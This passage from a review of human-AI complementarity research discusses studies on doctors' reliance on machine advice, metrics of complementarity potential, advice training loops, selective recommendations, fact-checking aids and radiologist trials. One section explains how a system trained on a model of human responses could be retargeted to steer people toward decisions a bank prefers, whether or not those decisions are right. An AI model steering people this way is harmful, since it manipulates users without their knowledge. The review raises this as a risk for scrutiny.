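| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

Doctors gave up right answers most often in the last study, where the machine was least accurate relative to them and where the pair succeeded. If a dominant machine wore down their resistance, they should have done so most often in the first four studies. Giving up right answers did matter for the inflamed lesions, where the doctors would have beaten the machine if they had kept all of theirs. But even there, they gave up only 61 right answers to the machine, while they rejected 350 corrections.

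Comparing inflamed lesions with ulcerative colitis suggests a simpler reason for the pattern. In both tasks, the doctors accepted about a third of the machine's corrections. People who mostly stick to their own judgment end up slightly more accurate than they would be alone. That is enough for complementarity if they were already better than the machine, as with colitis, but usually not if the machine was better. None of the seven studies found complementarity when the machine was more accurate than the doctors.

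A better machine is also harder to improve on, even for people with sensible habits. Suppose only the machine is right in 140 cases, and the person accepts its answer in 100 of them. Only the person is right in another 25, and they keep their own answer in 20 of those. This person follows most good advice and resists most bad advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. But their overrides are right 20 times and wrong 40 times, so the pair does worse than the machine alone.

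The counts don't rule out a dominance trap in other settings. All these doctors had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, which may have made them stubborn. People who see the advice first may defer more. Doctors also accepted far more corrections in the two studies that used a working AI tool (spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions) than in the five with simulated machines. With only seven studies, which differ in many ways, it is hard to tell whether this is a coincidence.

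### How much there was to gain

The reliance patterns record only whether answers are right or wrong, so they don't suit estimates such as prices. They also don't measure how large a gain was possible. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) addresses both limitations.

They begin with whichever party has the lower average loss. That loss is the *complementarity potential*, because a perfect pair would remove all of it. If ℓ₁ is this party's loss on a case and ℓ₂ is the other party's, then

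potential = average of max(0, ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) + average of min(ℓ₁, ℓ₂)

The inherent potential is the gain a pair can realise by taking the weaker party's answer wherever that answer is better. The collaborative potential is the gain it can realise only by finding an answer better than either party's own. The *complementarity effect* is what the pair actually gains over the better party.

In Hemmer and colleagues' example of 25 cases, the machine makes 13 errors and the person makes 15, including 5 cases that both get wrong. The potential is the machine's 13 errors, of which 8 are inherent because the person gets those cases right, and 5 are collaborative because both get them wrong. The pair makes 9 errors, so the effect is 4, or 31% of the potential. The pair gets 3 of the 8 inherent cases and 3 of the 5 collaborative cases right, but it also gets 2 cases wrong that the machine had right. Hemmer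 and colleagues subtract such losses from the collaborative part, which leaves an effect of 3 inherent and 1 collaborative.

The knee MRI study shows why the subtraction matters. The machine made 306 errors, and the radiologists' first answers were right in 223 of those cases. They kept 202 of these answers, realising 91% of the inherent potential. But they also overrode the machine 249 times when it was right.

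Hemmer and colleagues used the method to test what side information is worth. They asked people to estimate the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with the prediction of a model that knew each house's address, size and number of rooms. Some participants also saw a photograph of the house, which the model never did. The analysis covers 101 people:

| Average error or gain | Without photograph | With photograph |
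|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Machine alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with machine | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Inherent effect | $14,468 | $27,860 |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 |
| Total effect | $2,985 | $15,071 |

The lead over the machine was statistically clear with the photograph, but could have been due to chance without it. The photograph increased the inherent potential and helped people use more of it (45% instead of 34%). Since the model was the same in both groups, the extra gain came from what the person could see.

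In a second experiment, 144 people sorted distorted photographs with one of two machines. Each machine was wrong about 4 of the 15 images, but one, the complementary machine, had learned from human answers to do well where people tend to fail. People alone had an error rate of about 30%, which fell to 25% with the ordinary machine and 15% with the complementary one. The researchers had selected the images so that the two machines would have equal error rates. On the full set of test images, the complementary machine's error rate was 34%, compared with 27% for the ordinary one.

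A weakness of the method is that it counts luck as potential. Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases and its human partner answers by tossing a coin. The coin will be right in about 10 of the machine's 20 errors, so the inherent potential is about 10 cases. Nobody could realise this potential, because nothing identifies those cases beforehand. Some of the $42,995 in the group without photographs may also be due to luck.

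### Information that people leave unused

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, count only what somebody could use in advance. Their measure resembles the marginal value of a signal, but it starts from the decisions a party actually made, on the reasoning that any information a person uses must leave a trace in their decisions. Let *D* be those decisions and *V* some further signal, such as the machine's prediction or a feature of the case. The value that the party left unused is

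R(*D*, *V*) − R(*D*)

R is the average score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the information in brackets and knows how it has related to outcomes in the past. A researcher trains one model to predict the outcome from the person's decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal. The researcher then uses each model's predictions to choose the best action in every case, and the estimate is the difference between the two average scores. For the coin-tosser the answer is zero, because the coin adds nothing to the machine's prediction.

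Guo and colleagues applied the calculation in both directions to chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the outcome. Each of five image-reading models contained information missing from the radiologists' written reports, and vice versa. This is evidence that combining them could help, though no radiologist in this analysis worked with a model.

Applied to data from an earlier experiment on fake videos with 5,524 participants, the method showed that people used little of the machine's information. The machine's predictions contained about 65% of all the usable information, and people's own decisions about 15%. After people had seen the machine's predictions, their decisions contained about 30%, less than half of what they would have had by copying the machine. The method also identified clues that each missed. People could have gained more than the machine from attending to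 flickering faces, while the machine had more to gain from information about whether the video showed someone with dark skin.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether this measure can identify the better adviser when two models are about equally accurate. They had 421 people estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, before and after seeing a model's prediction. People saw six facts about each house, two of which were hard to interpret because their names and values were disguised. One model used all six facts, with noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that people could understand. The models' average errors were 14.3% and 14.5%. By the new measure, however, the first model gave people more than twice as much unused information, worth 4.6 percentage points of error compared with 2.0 for the second.

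The difference in what people gained was much smaller. Averaged over several ways of presenting the advice, their error fell by 6.2 percentage points with the first model and 6.0 with the second. When the display highlighted the facts from which the model had drawn information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. A large amount of unused information therefore gives people room to improve, but they may need help to use it. The researchers had also built the difference between the models into the experiment, whereas in ordinary use a developer would first have to find such a difference.

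The measure depends on how much of a person's thinking the decisions record. A doctor who says only "yes" or "no" may be nearly certain of some answers and unsure of others. Because the answers don't record that difference, the method may credit the machine with information the doctor already had. Asking for probabilities instead would reduce this problem.

### Skill at working with a machine

A person who gets more out of a machine than a colleague does may be better at the task, or better at using the machine. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separate the two with item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. In the simplest version of the model, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Estimating ability and difficulty together allows fair comparison of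 people who answered different questions. Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, as well as the AI's own ability.

Riedl and Weidmann fitted the model to data on 667 people. Access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, raised them by 23 points. Copying the machine's answers could produce gains like these, so the evidence for two separate abilities is more informative. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews the work, a statistical model with separate abilities predicted people's answers better than one with a single ability, by about five standard errors.

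The review also reports that people who benefited more from the AI on questions it could solve alone tended to benefit more on questions it could not, with a correlation of 0.80. This is a reason to doubt that people were simply handing over the questions the AI could solve, since the benefit should then have been confined to those questions.

People who were good at working out what others think and know (theory of mind) did better when working with the AI, but not when working alone. For people who scored zero on this skill, the estimated benefit of the AI was about zero, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the AI could have helped or harmed them substantially. If this pattern holds up, some of the credit for a good assisted score belongs to the person, but for a skill that has little to do with judging the cases. A loan officer, for example, could get better at questioning a model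 without learning anything about loans.

### The baseline decides the verdict

All these methods compare the human-machine pair with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, ran a classroom game in which 69 people managed a shop's stock. In each period they chose how much of a product to order, without knowing future demand or, sometimes, whether an order would arrive. The score was profit as a share of the most the shop could have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over. A conventional formula recommended orders, and in some conditions a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reviewed these recommendations and suggested its own order.

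When people made the final decision after seeing both recommendations, they scored 0.534. How impressive that is depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 | 0.158 |
| Person with formula | 0.466 | 0.068 |
| Language model with formula, no person | 0.482 | 0.052 |
| Better of the last two for each product, averaged | 0.484 | 0.050 |
| Each person's own better alternative, averaged | not measured directly | about 0.02 |

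Baek and colleagues report complementarity based on a result of 0.534 against 0.484, a gain of about 10% that is very unlikely to be chance. But the people in their "human alone" condition had the formula, and nobody played without any recommendation, so the experiment can't show how much better people did than they would have done unaided. It does show that people and the language model each improved the other's decisions. People mostly helped by reacting to sudden changes in demand, allowing for the seasons and noticing lost orders that the language model had overlooked.

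People's average score with the machine can beat both their average alone and the machine's score, even if no one beats the higher of their own score and the machine's. Suppose the machine scores 50, and two people score 40 and 60 alone, which also averages 50. With the machine, the weaker person copies it and gets 50, while the stronger ignores it and gets 60, so their average rises to 55. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated the average gain over each person's own score or the machine's, whichever was higher. This gain, shown in the last row of the table, was 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022 for the three products, and only the first was clearly above zero.

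They also calculated that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the product, did better with the language model than with either alternative. Each person played each product only once, so the estimate compares different people. It is the largest gap between the distribution of scores with the language model and the distribution of better alternatives. With only about 20 players in each group, that gap would usually be above zero even if the two underlying distributions were the same, so the lower end of the range is weak evidence.

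Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes a much harder baseline, the better of the two answers in each case. Someone who only chooses between the person's answer and the machine's can at best equal this baseline, and only by picking the closer answer every time. In Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment, the baseline had an average error of $101,110, compared with $148,009 for people who had the machine and the photograph. The baseline is more useful as a measure of how much room for improvement is left than as a condition for success.

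### A score that arrives too late

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* raises four objections to complementarity as a standard for success. First, complementarity has little theory behind it to explain how a person and a machine combine their answers. Second, nobody can calculate it until the correct answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the machine about the current patient. Third, it measures only relative accuracy, so a poor doctor and a poor machine can achieve it by being slightly more accurate together than either is alone. Fourth, it is a yes-or-no measure that counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one and leaves out the time and effort the improvement took.

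To fix this, the paper treats complementarity as evidence of reliability rather than as the goal. It borrows from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The process here is a doctor using a machine in a fixed way. A patient has reason to accept the resulting diagnosis if that process is reliable, and a record of complementarity is one sign that it is. Other signs include a well-chosen outcome to predict, checks on new groups of patients, training for the doctors and monitoring after the machine is updated.

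On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient. A doctor who always defers to a perfect machine is part of a reliable process but can't beat the machine. The view answers the objections about relative accuracy and cost, because the other evidence can cover them. It only partly answers the objection about timing, because a past record supports the next diagnosis only while the machine, the doctors and the patients stay much the same, and machine-learning models change often.

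### What a study has to compare

Before crediting a gain to the person, researchers need to measure the accuracy of the person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases, and check whether the person just copied the machine. If they recorded the person's answers before showing the advice, they can calculate how someone who accepted advice equally often, but at random, would have scored. Only a score above that is evidence that the person can tell good advice from bad.

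When a study records a first answer before showing the advice, the person looks at each case twice. Some of the radiologists' 47 corrections may have come from the second look, and 12 times they changed an answer even though the machine agreed with it. Researchers could measure this effect with a control group that reconsiders its answers without advice. Asking for a first answer may also change how people treat the advice, so a study that aims to predict behaviour at work should include a group that sees the advice as it would appear there.

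None of these comparisons measures retained skill. To measure that, researchers have to test people on new cases without the machine, against a control group that practiced the same amount without it. If the loan officer goes from 70% to 74% after a month with the model, but officers who spent the month deciding similar loans alone reach 73%, only one point of the improvement is due to the model. People also need a chance to learn during the study, for example through outcome feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that most experiments use designs that don't help people learn.

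## Laboratory experiments that optimise the machine for the person's decisions

Once researchers can measure how well people decide with a machine's help, they can train the machine to improve those decisions instead of its own accuracy. Hilgard and colleagues tried this in three small experiments. Later researchers have mostly changed simpler things, such as which recommendation people see, when they see it, or how much of the machine's working they see with it.

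### Training through a model of the person

In a neural network that predicts loan repayment, the early layers turn the applicant's file into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and the last layer turns those numbers into a prediction. Hilgard and colleagues replace the last layer with a person. A drawing program converts the numbers into an image, such as a plot or a face, and the person looks at it and decides.

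Ordinary training minimises E[ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*))], where *f*(*x*) is the action that the prediction implies. Hilgard and colleagues put the person's response to the advice, *h*(γ(*x*)), in its place and minimise

E[ℓ(*y*, *h*(γ(*x*)))]

This causes a technical problem. To train a network, a computer works out for each of its internal settings whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. For that it needs a formula for every step between the case and the loss, and nobody has a formula for *h*. Hilgard and colleagues therefore use a stand-in, written ĥ, which is a small network that imitates people's decisions. Training goes round in a loop:

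1. The current network turns a sample of cases into pictures, and people decide each case with its picture in view.
2. The researchers fit the stand-in to those decisions, right or wrong. If *a* is what a person did, they minimise ℓ(*a*, ĥ(γ(*x*))).
3. They keep the stand-in fixed and adjust the network that makes the pictures, so that the stand-in's decisions match the true outcomes. This minimises ℓ(*y*, ĥ(γ(*x*))).
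4. The pictures have now changed, and the stand-in may no longer predict how people react to them, so the loop starts again with fresh human decisions.

The stand-in only has to model people well enough to show which changes to the pictures would help. The loop isn't guaranteed to find the best pictures, and inconsistent participants can lead it towards poor ones.

### Scatterplots and faces

In the simplest experiment, each case was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions. The points formed an X or an O from one angle but looked like noise from most others. Twelve computer science students had to name the letter from flat plots of the clouds. After each round of 15 plots, the method used the student's answers to rotate the view. Average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, and nine of the twelve students reached 100%. If those nine all scored 100% in the fifth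 round, the other three must have averaged about 64%, so the method hardly helped them.

The improvement came from the picture, not from the students becoming better at the task. Nobody told them the right answers, and they had already been through five practice rounds. When the test began again from an arbitrary view, they did only three percentage points better than at the start of practice. Even with the better picture, they did worse than a program, which could classify the clouds perfectly even from a view that people found unintelligible and therefore useless.

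The loan experiment used real records from Lending Club, an American online lender, and about 5,000 decisions by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw the main facts about a loan beside a realistic face representing a computer assistant, not the applicant. The network controlled the face's appearance, including how happy, trustworthy or old it looked. About half the loans had ended in default, so guessing would be right about half the time.

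At first the faces' expressions were arbitrary, and people did worse with them than with no advice. After six rounds of training, accuracy with the faces was 69%, compared with 57.5% without advice. Other participants saw the machine's predicted probability of repayment and got 70% right, while the machine alone got 73%. Hilgard and colleagues had not expected the faces to beat the predicted probabilities, since online workers know little about lending and tend to follow whatever forecast they see. They wanted to find out whether an abstract picture could convey useful advice while leaving people to think about the case.

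As a control, Hilgard and colleagues shuffled the faces among loans for which the stand-in expected the same decision. Accuracy fell, which wouldn't have happened if each face had conveyed only "approve" or "deny". The faces could still have conveyed a numerical forecast, because forecasts also vary among the loans that people would approve. Hilgard and colleagues point out that no single facial trait tracked people's decisions closely, but that would also be true if a score were spread over several traits. The faces reflected the interest rate more strongly than any other fact about the loan, and a lender sets that rate partly according to how risky the loan looks.

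### The simulated doctors

The only gain over the machine alone came from a simulation in which doctors assess emergency patients. A patient's true risk score is one point for diabetes, one for heart disease, and zero to three for how long they waited before coming to hospital. Patients with more than three points are high-risk. The machine's inputs are the two diseases, race and income. The doctor also knows the delay. Because race and income are correlated with delay, the most accurate model uses them as a substitute for it, and it classifies 89.0% of patients correctly.

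Hilgard and colleagues programmed four kinds of doctor. For each kind, they compared the most accurate model with one trained for that doctor's way of using advice:

| What the simulated doctor does | With the most accurate model | With the model trained for that doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Always adds the delay to the machine's score | 67.4% | 100% |
| Adds it more often if the model puts little weight on race and income | 89.4% | 100% |
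| The same, but knows only whether the delay was long | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Never adds the delay | 89.1% | 89.1% |

The 67.4% reflects severe correlation neglect. A patient with diabetes and a delay worth two points has a true risk of three. The accurate model gives this patient a score of about three because race and income predict a long delay. The doctor then counts the delay again, adding two points, and raises a false alarm. A model that uses only the diseases gives the patient one point, so the doctor's two points bring the total to the correct three. By itself, that model would predict less accurately than the other because it ignores race and income.

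The machine is not given the delay, even in training, but it can learn to allow for it. When a patient turns out to be sicker than the diseases explain, the delay was probably long, so what the doctor must have known can be roughly inferred from past outcomes.

These scores show what is possible if the designer has a correct model of the doctor. The researchers specified the doctors' behaviour and made the outcome depend only on information available to the doctor or the machine. Perfect accuracy was therefore possible, which is rarely true with real patients.

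### A recommendation that allows for what people know

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested a similar idea on 1,083 people. Each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants, who were either good or bad. Participants knew each applicant's role and had a chart showing that all engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. The algorithm had the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Perfect use of either role or personality type alone would make 76% of decisions correct.

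The predictive algorithm made the best recommendation for each personality type across all roles. The complementary algorithm left engineers out of its calculation, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway. The two algorithms differed only on type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, so the predictive algorithm recommended hiring them. Most of those who weren't engineers were bad, so the complementary algorithm recommended against hiring them. Two other versions made no recommendation for types B and C, where the participant's knowledge of the role was a better guide.

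| Recommendation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

An algorithm alone could reach at most 76%. Participants who saw the predictive recommendations overrode about a fifth of them and did only as well as the algorithm, so overriding didn't help them overall. The other three groups did better than both the algorithm and the people without advice, which shows complementarity with real people. Part of their gain came from their side information, because they often overrode the advice for engineers and were right to do so. The rest came from designing the recommendations with those overrides in mind.

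McLaughlin and Spiess attribute the result to the general fact that a recommendation matters only if it changes a decision. To judge whether "don't hire" is good advice for type E, a designer should look only at the type E applicants whom the manager would otherwise hire but would turn down on the algorithm's advice. Ordinary training instead uses the average over all applicants, which is right only if people always follow the advice.

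The winning algorithm made a recommendation about every applicant, and participants chose which ones to follow. Stanford University's article *Researchers develop AI approach with human decision-makers in mind* inaccurately said that it "offered selective recommendations" where people were likely to be unsure. The version that combined both ideas should have been the best, since an ideal reasoner would have been 96% correct with it, but people did no better with it than with the simpler one. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question wrong about how their algorithm worked. The benefits were larger among those who answered every question correctly.

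An employer does not know in advance which applicants are good. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest starting from records of unassisted decisions, finding the kinds of case in which people tend to be wrong, and recommending the opposite decision in those cases. These records don't show how people will respond to advice, and they usually show how an applicant turned out only if the applicant was hired. The method therefore needs either assumptions about how people will respond and how rejected applicants would have turned out, or a trial that randomly varies the recommendations.

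### When to advise, and how much

A designer can also leave the machine's predictions unchanged and control when people see them. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), Noti and Chen asked 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Each worker first gave an estimate for a defendant. The worker then saw the risk algorithm's estimate, and could revise their own, only if a second model, trained on 6,250 earlier human estimates, predicted that the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth.

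This second model made the right choice 74% of the time and showed advice in 37% of cases. Noti and Chen compared it with other arrangements on two scores. The linear score is 1 − |*y* − *p*| and the quadratic score is 1 − (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is the estimate and *y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

| Arrangement | Linear score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.560 | 0.719 |
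| Advice at random times | 0.578 | 0.755 |
| Advice every time | 0.578 | 0.770 |
| Advice when the second model recommends it | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Advice exactly when the algorithm is closer | 0.653 | 0.825 |
| Algorithm alone | about 0.60 | about 0.80 |

People with selective advice clearly did better than those with constant advice. They did better than the algorithm alone on the linear score and worse on the quadratic one, and Noti and Chen conclude that they performed on a par with the algorithm. The lead on the linear score is weak evidence for complementarity, because that score penalises honest estimates. If a defendant has a 30% chance of violating the terms, an answer of 30% scores 0.58 on average, while 0% scores 0.70. Noti and Chen report that 32.6% of defendants in their data were violators, so someone who answered 0% for every defendant would score about 0.67, more than any group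 in the table. The quadratic score rewards honest estimates, but answering 30% for every defendant would score about 0.78, the same as the people with selective advice.

The arrangement in the fifth row beats the algorithm on both scores, but it requires knowing the outcome in advance. It shows how much choosing better moments could improve the scores.

Part of the benefit may have come from showing advice less often. People adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 74% of the time when they saw advice selectively and 31% when they saw it in every case. Even when the advice came at random, those who happened to get less of it followed it more. Constant advice also changed people's own first estimates. Without advice, people answered 0% for about a tenth of defendants, and those answers were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never gave 0%, and people who always saw its estimates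 almost stopped giving it too, while people with selective advice continued to.

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) adapted the help to the person as well as the case. The task was to choose exercises for people. In a preliminary study, 142 participants received four kinds of help at random, including a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and help on request. A learning program then learned from these records which kind tended to lead to the best results, given the machine's uncertainty and the participant's "need for cognition", a personality measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort.

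In experiments with 316 and 964 people, help chosen to maximise accuracy led to more correct decisions than any fixed kind of help, and the researchers report complementarity. They also trained a version to maximise what people learned about exercise. It produced more learning than the accuracy version only in the smaller experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. Those people also rarely asked for help when they had to request it, so offering help only on request may miss some of the people who need it.

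### A short list instead of an answer

When a question has many possible answers, the machine can rule some out and leave the person to choose among the rest. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, build such lists with conformal prediction, a method that controls how often the right answer is missing. The designer picks an error rate α, such as 5%. The method then tests the classifier on cases with known answers to find the cut-off for including an answer at which about that share of lists omit the right one. A smaller α makes these omissions rarer but the lists longer, which leaves more work for the person.

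To find the best α, the researchers try several values on real people and drop the worse ones. They speed this up by assuming that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter list that contained it. A single decision then provides evidence about many values of α.

In their experiment, 2,751 people made 194,407 decisions about what photographs showed. The strict version required people to choose from the list, while the lenient version also let them give an answer outside it. People were more accurate under the strict version, even though anyone whose list lacked the right answer was certain to be wrong. Under the lenient version, people evidently chose answers outside the list more often when it contained the right answer than when it didn't. This comparison cannot show whether people were more accurate than the machine alone. Hilgard and colleagues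 hoped to improve decisions while leaving more room for human judgment, but in this experiment people made better decisions with less room.

The idea adds little to a yes-or-no decision such as whether to grant a loan. The list of answers contains either one answer or both, so the strict version amounts to delegation, in which the machine decides some cases and the person decides the others without advice.

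### Machines that make human mistakes

In principle, a machine that fails where people succeed can help people most, but its mistakes may look absurd and put them off. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) studied this trade-off in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*. They first had 305 people judge whether faces were older than 21, whether defendants would commit another crime, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They then built artificial advisers that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. One kind was wrong only on questions most people found hard, another only on those most people found easy, and a third at random. In the main experiment, 596 people answered each question before and after seeing an adviser's answer.

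People rated the adviser with human-like mistakes as more accurate, although it was not. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time, compared with 26% for the adviser whose mistakes were unlike people's. But the second adviser disagreed with them far more often, in 57% of cases instead of 26%, so it changed more answers overall. It also raised accuracy slightly more, by a margin that was only just statistically significant. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured augmentation, meaning improvement over people's own first answers.

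They found no evidence that either kind of adviser helped people tell good advice from bad, but their own estimates suggest otherwise. When an adviser disagreed with them, people accepted about 47% of the good advice and 34% of the bad from the human-like adviser, and about 36% of the good and 12% of the bad from the one unlike humans. People could probably judge the second adviser's advice better because it made its mistakes on easy questions, where they were sure of themselves. This fits the results for Hemmer and colleagues' complementary machine and Mahmood and colleagues' reweighted one, which also concentrated on what people find hard.

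An update can make a machine more accurate but the team of person and machine less accurate, because what the person has learned about the machine's mistakes can become outdated. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 loan applications right and is wrong about all 20 from self-employed people. An officer who has noticed this accepts the model's answers on the other 80 and decides those 20 alone. If the officer gets them right, the team gets all 100 right. An update then raises the model's score to 90, with five mistakes among the self-employed and five new ones among everyone else. If the officer keeps working the same way, they accept the five new mistakes and the team's score drops to 95. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues proposed training updates with an extra penalty for new errors.

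### Evidence or a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of a machine's reasoning to show people. They had people judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict with a confidence level. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individuals and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

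The researchers first tested delegation. The fact-checker was unsure about 280 sentences and got only 60.5% of them right, while the majority vote got 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and the others to the machine raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain from complementarity of about 30 more correct answers. The researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on the same data, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

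They then tested whether the fact-checker could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Nine groups each saw a different selection from its output, and a tenth group got no help and was right 69.3% of the time. Only the search results and quotations, shown without any reasoning or verdict, produced a statistically clear improvement, raising accuracy to 73.3%. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence got 79.3% of the sentences right, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did no harm, as they got 64.0% right, compared with 61.5% without help. People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict did better still when the verdict was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

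This favours showing evidence, though one success in nine attempts may be partly luck. With a fresh set of majority votes from people who saw the evidence, the combined accuracy was 91.3%, two points more than with unassisted people. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because Jain and colleagues had collected the unassisted votes earlier, when the same pool of people had less experience of the task. In a final round, individuals without help got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%, and delegation to unassisted people reached 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made people less accurate.

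The delegation gain may not carry over to other tasks either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) combined human and AI judgments in a similar way on a wider range of problems and gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect choice between the two answers could have added at most 8.9 points.

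### Fitting a machine to people can also steer them

The training loop of Hilgard and colleagues would work just as well for a dishonest purpose. If a bank replaced the true outcome, *y*, with *t*, the decision the bank would like its officers to make, training would minimise

E[ℓ(*t*, *h*(γ(*x*)))]

and the pictures would become better at producing that decision, whether or not it was right. The stand-in helps with either goal, because it records what moves people.

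The loan experiment gives some reason for concern, because arbitrary faces lowered people's accuracy. After training, 83% of participants who saw faces said they had relied on the loan data at least as much as on the face, while 47% of those who saw a numerical prediction said the same about the prediction. Yet even people who said they relied mainly on the data became more accurate as the faces improved. Hilgard and colleagues suggest that these people may have misreported their method, been influenced without realising it, or already been good at reading the data. If they were influenced without realising it, they might not have noticed a misleading face either.

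Hilgard and colleagues accept that systems built to promote particular decisions need ethical and legal scrutiny, and they compare the dangers with those of persuasive technology. They want such systems used only where the system's objective matches its users' goals and users know what they are revealing about how they think. Their set-up assumes shared goals, since everyone agrees on the loss function. A bank and its loan officer may disagree, for example if the bank earns fees on loans that the officer thinks the customer can't afford.

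Some of the later designs are easier to check. Noti and Chen kept the risk algorithm separate from the model that decides when to show its estimates. The risk algorithm is trained only for accuracy, so nothing in its training rewards shading an estimate to influence someone. Somebody could still train the other model to steer people by hiding unwelcome estimates, but an auditor could look for a pattern in what it withheld. McLaughlin and Spiess showed participants the complete rule behind their recommendations, and the complementary algorithm still produced the best decisions, so in that experiment fitting the advice to people's behaviour did not depend on hiding how it worked.

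## Trials with doctors and other professionals

In a large experiment, radiologists made no better use of a machine's advice, at least on average, than participants in the laboratory experiments did, even though doctors know their subject and often ask colleagues for a second opinion. Most of the laboratory participants were online workers who knew little about lending, bail or hiring.

### Chest X-rays with and without the patient's history

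Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 radiologists, mostly recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether to treat or follow up. The main results concern two broad conditions, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and centre of the chest.

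Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read X-rays with the patient's history, with predictions from CheXpert, with both, or with neither. CheXpert is an image-recognition model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It is side information, because CheXpert never receives it, and it can matter a good deal to the diagnosis. For example, an opacity on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests the pus of pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

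Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to read every case with the patient's history. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. A radiologist's error is how far their probability was from 100% if the condition was counted as present, or from 0% if it wasn't. An answer of 20% for a patient without the condition is an error of 0.20.

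| What the radiologist had | Average error |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 |
| X-ray and machine's predictions | 0.229 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 |
| X-ray, history and machine's predictions | 0.221 |

Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' error by 4%, a statistically significant reduction. Seeing the machine's predictions had no detectable effect on their error, even though CheXpert separated sick from healthy patients better than 78% of the radiologists did. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the machine's when its predictions were shown.

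Like Noti and Chen's linear score, this measure of error penalises honest doubt. The conditions were present in only about 15% of the readings, so someone who answered 0% every time would have an average error of about 0.15, lower than that of any group in the table. Agarwal and colleagues also scored the readings in six other ways, for example after correcting each radiologist's tendency to give probabilities that were too high or too low. The estimated effect of the machine ranged from 0.006 better to 0.019 worse, which supports the finding that it brought no large average gain. The evidence that the history helped is weaker, because the benefit was statistically clear in only three of the six. CheXpert's lead over the radiologists also depends on the standard used. It beat 43% of them when judged against the consensus of the other participants instead of the five specialists, although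 that standard favours people who share their colleagues' habits.

### How a good prediction misled them

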